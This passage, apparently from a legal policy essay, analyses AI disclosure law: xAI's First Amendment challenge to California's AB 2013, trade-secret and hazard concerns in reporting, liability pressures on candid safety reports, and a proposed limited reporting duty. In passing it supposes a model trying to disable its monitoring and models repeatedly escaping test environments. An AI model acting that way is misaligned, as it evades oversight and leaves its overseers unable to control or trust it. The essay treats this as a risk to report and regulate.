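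The patent system encouraged over-disclosure by combining a wide duty to disclose with one very heavy sanction. An AI law could avoid much of this by reserving its heaviest sanction for deliberate concealment. It could also borrow the insurance rule of fair presentation and require developers to put the most serious facts first. Over-disclosure may also be easier to manage in AI, since a regulator would deal with only a few large developers and could tell each one what it found useful.

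Under the Federal Circuit's materiality test, an omitted fact is material if disclosing it would have changed the outcome. The test is a poor model for smaller penalties, because it makes more sense for cancelling a permission than for imposing a modest fine. California and New York do not approve models before release, so there is usually no decision that an omitted fact would have reversed.

### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

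American developers can also object that a disclosure duty violates the First Amendment by forcing them to speak. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has made this argument against AB 2013, a California law in force since January 2026. The law requires developers of publicly available generative AI systems to publish a high-level summary, covering 12 topics, of their training data. xAI sued on 29 December 2025 and published a limited summary the next day.

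The outcome of xAI's challenge to California's AB2013 may depend on how strictly the courts examine the law. Under strict scrutiny, which xAI wants, the state must show a compelling interest and a rule closely fitted to it. Intermediate scrutiny requires a substantial interest and a rule no more extensive than necessary. Sokhansanj (2026) explains in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that the Supreme Court's *Zauderer* decision generally allows a more lenient test for "purely factual and non-controversial" commercial disclosures.

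On 4 March 2026 federal judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. He treated the summaries as likely commercial speech, because they help people choose between products, and applied intermediate scrutiny. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he found a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win its free-speech claim, but not the likelihood of success it needed to have the law blocked.

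xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which heard arguments on 18 November 2026. The judges appeared sceptical of the company's case and mentioned recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, reports Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. One of them, Danielle Forrest, also asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, and AB 2013 remains in effect, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* The appeal concerns only whether to block the law temporarily, so a ruling may leave the main constitutional questions open.

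A broad ruling for xAI could still endanger other laws. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* names SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer whose organisation filed a brief supporting California, told Transformer that repeated requests to block such laws could pause them unpredictably even if companies eventually lose. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes another brief supporting California, which argues that courts should apply less strict review to laws that give the public accurate information about commercial products.

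A duty to volunteer facts to a regulator in confidence would probably be easier to defend than AB 2013. Bernal distinguished between making a company speak directly to the public and making it report to the government, and he put AB 2013 in the first group. But in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked part of a California reporting law because it forced companies to express views on controversial subjects. That part required social media companies to report how they defined and handled subjects such as hate speech.

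A legislature can reduce that risk by asking for facts, such as "the model completed the simulated attack in 12 of 40 attempts", rather than contestable judgements, such as "the model is too dangerous to release".

xAI also argues that AB 2013 is too vague, partly because its list of topics is not exhaustive. Bernal was not persuaded, but a duty to report all "material" facts has no list at all and would be more exposed to this argument. Defining the term would help, as would penalising only people who knew that the fact was material.

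### Trade secrets and hazardous details

xAI's lawsuit includes a claim that AB 2013 takes its property by making it reveal trade secrets. In its written arguments, it says that even a partial account of its data sources could help rivals decide what to collect. Bernal accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret but found the company's claims too general. It had not alleged, for instance, that its own datasets were unique or that its methods of cleaning data were distinctive. Sokhansanj adds that OpenAI and Anthropic have published summaries without apparent difficulty.

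A confidential report avoids most of this problem. A regulator can usually understand an alarming result without learning how the developer trained the model. But if the government later discloses a developer's trade secrets, the developer's legal claim can depend on what the law promised when it filed. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a dispute over pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that a company could have a property claim if the government disclosed trade secrets it had promised by law to protect. The company had no such claim for data it submitted knowing that the law allowed disclosure. An AI statute should therefore settle its confidentiality rules before developers start filing.

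Some results are also dangerous to write down. A report explaining how a model helped design a pathogen could help an attacker, and a regulator holding such reports from every developer would attract hackers. Developers could instead file a short notice in which they name the model and state the type of danger, its severity, and whether safeguards contain it. Officials with security clearance could then examine the details at the developer's premises. Software security has a precedent called coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the people who can fix it before telling the public.

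This only works if the regulator has qualified staff and secure systems. A small state office might have neither, which is a reason to send the most hazardous information to a national authority.

### Whether liability silences frank discussion of risk

Lawyers already advise AI companies to word their statements carefully. Pao and colleagues suggest checking statements to investors for terms such as "all" and "every", and using plain language that is harder to measure against a statutory definition. They also warn that investors could use Connecticut's reports to officers as evidence that a company knew its public account of the risks was false.

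This is reasonable advice to a client, but it could make internal safety reports less useful. An engineer who expects an email to appear in court may write "unexpected behaviour" when she means that the model tried to disable its monitoring. California's and New York's bans on misleading statements create similar pressure, since a company can comply with them by saying nothing about catastrophic risk.

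A duty to report partly corrects that imbalance, because staying silent about a serious danger then carries a risk too. But the duty doesn't make people write candidly in the first place, so it needs to come with some protection for those who do.

Since the 1970s, pilots and others have been able to send confidential reports of aviation safety problems to a system run by NASA rather than the FAA, the aviation regulator. If someone reports an unintentional violation within 10 days and meets certain other conditions, the FAA generally does not fine them or suspend their licence. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents. An aviation statute published by govinfo also bars the FAA from publicly releasing certain safety information that companies submitted voluntarily.

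Protection should cover the report and not the conduct it describes. Otherwise a developer could knowingly release a dangerous model, file a notice the same day and claim immunity. Kierans and colleagues argue that good documentation can even reduce a careful company's liability. They rely on nuclear-security research involving judges, lawyers and insurers, so their conclusion may not hold for AI, where courts have much less experience. California's use of OpenAI's own disclosures in its lawsuit also gives developers a reason to doubt that conclusion.

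### Drafting a limited duty

A limited duty answers more of these objections than a general one, provided its authors make several choices carefully. One possible version would be:

| Choice | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| Whose knowledge counts | Named officers responsible for training, safety and security, including anything that a reasonable internal reporting system would have told them |
| Trigger | Any result or event that an officer recognises could lead the regulator to act, and any that crosses a danger level set in advance |
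| Deadline | A short confidential notice within two working days of an officer learning the fact, with details to follow |
| Sanction | None for an innocent error that the developer promptly corrects, fines for careless failures, and loss of any permission only for deliberately hiding a fact that would have changed the decision |

Naming officers lets a company know whose knowledge matters, but it also tempts employees to keep bad news from those officers. The rule therefore also covers what a reasonable reporting system would have revealed. Regular summaries like Connecticut's could be part of that system.

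The trigger needs to include both an officer's judgement and fixed danger levels, because each has a weakness on its own. A developer could benefit from leaving results unanalysed if only the officer's judgement counted, while fixed levels alone would miss unfamiliar dangers, which are the reason for having the rule. The trigger should also cover patterns of minor incidents, such as repeated escapes from test environments.

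The nuclear deadline is two working days, which may be too short to establish what happened. The first notice should therefore contain only what the officer knows, and the law should require the developer to correct it as the facts become clearer. Unlike the NRC's policy, the rule in the table would protect an innocent developer even if an official had already relied on the error. That is more generous, but it gives a developer a reason to come forward at any stage.

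The penalty for deliberately withholding results is the hardest part to get right. If disclosing a result would cost a developer $50 million and the regulator discovers a quarter of hidden results, the fine must exceed $200 million to make hiding it unprofitable. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is far below that. The legislature could raise the fine, threaten to withdraw the developer's permission, or make discovery more likely by protecting and rewarding whistleblowers. An advantage of better detection is that it doesn't frighten honest developers into sending everything they have.

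In Problem A, the two days would start when one of the named officers learned of the missing training stage, and a developer that then filed the correct total would face no penalty for the original mistake. If an engineer had found the stage months earlier but had no way to report it upwards, the developer would be at fault for its poor reporting system. Like a rule modelled on § 50.9, this one would work only if the law also covered developers just below the threshold.

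In Problem B, an officer who recognised the danger would have to report the result without being asked. The developer could keep the result private if it crossed no danger level and the officers had seen it but honestly thought it unimportant. A general duty to volunteer information would cover that result too, but it would punish the developer for missing a danger that the regulator had not imagined either.
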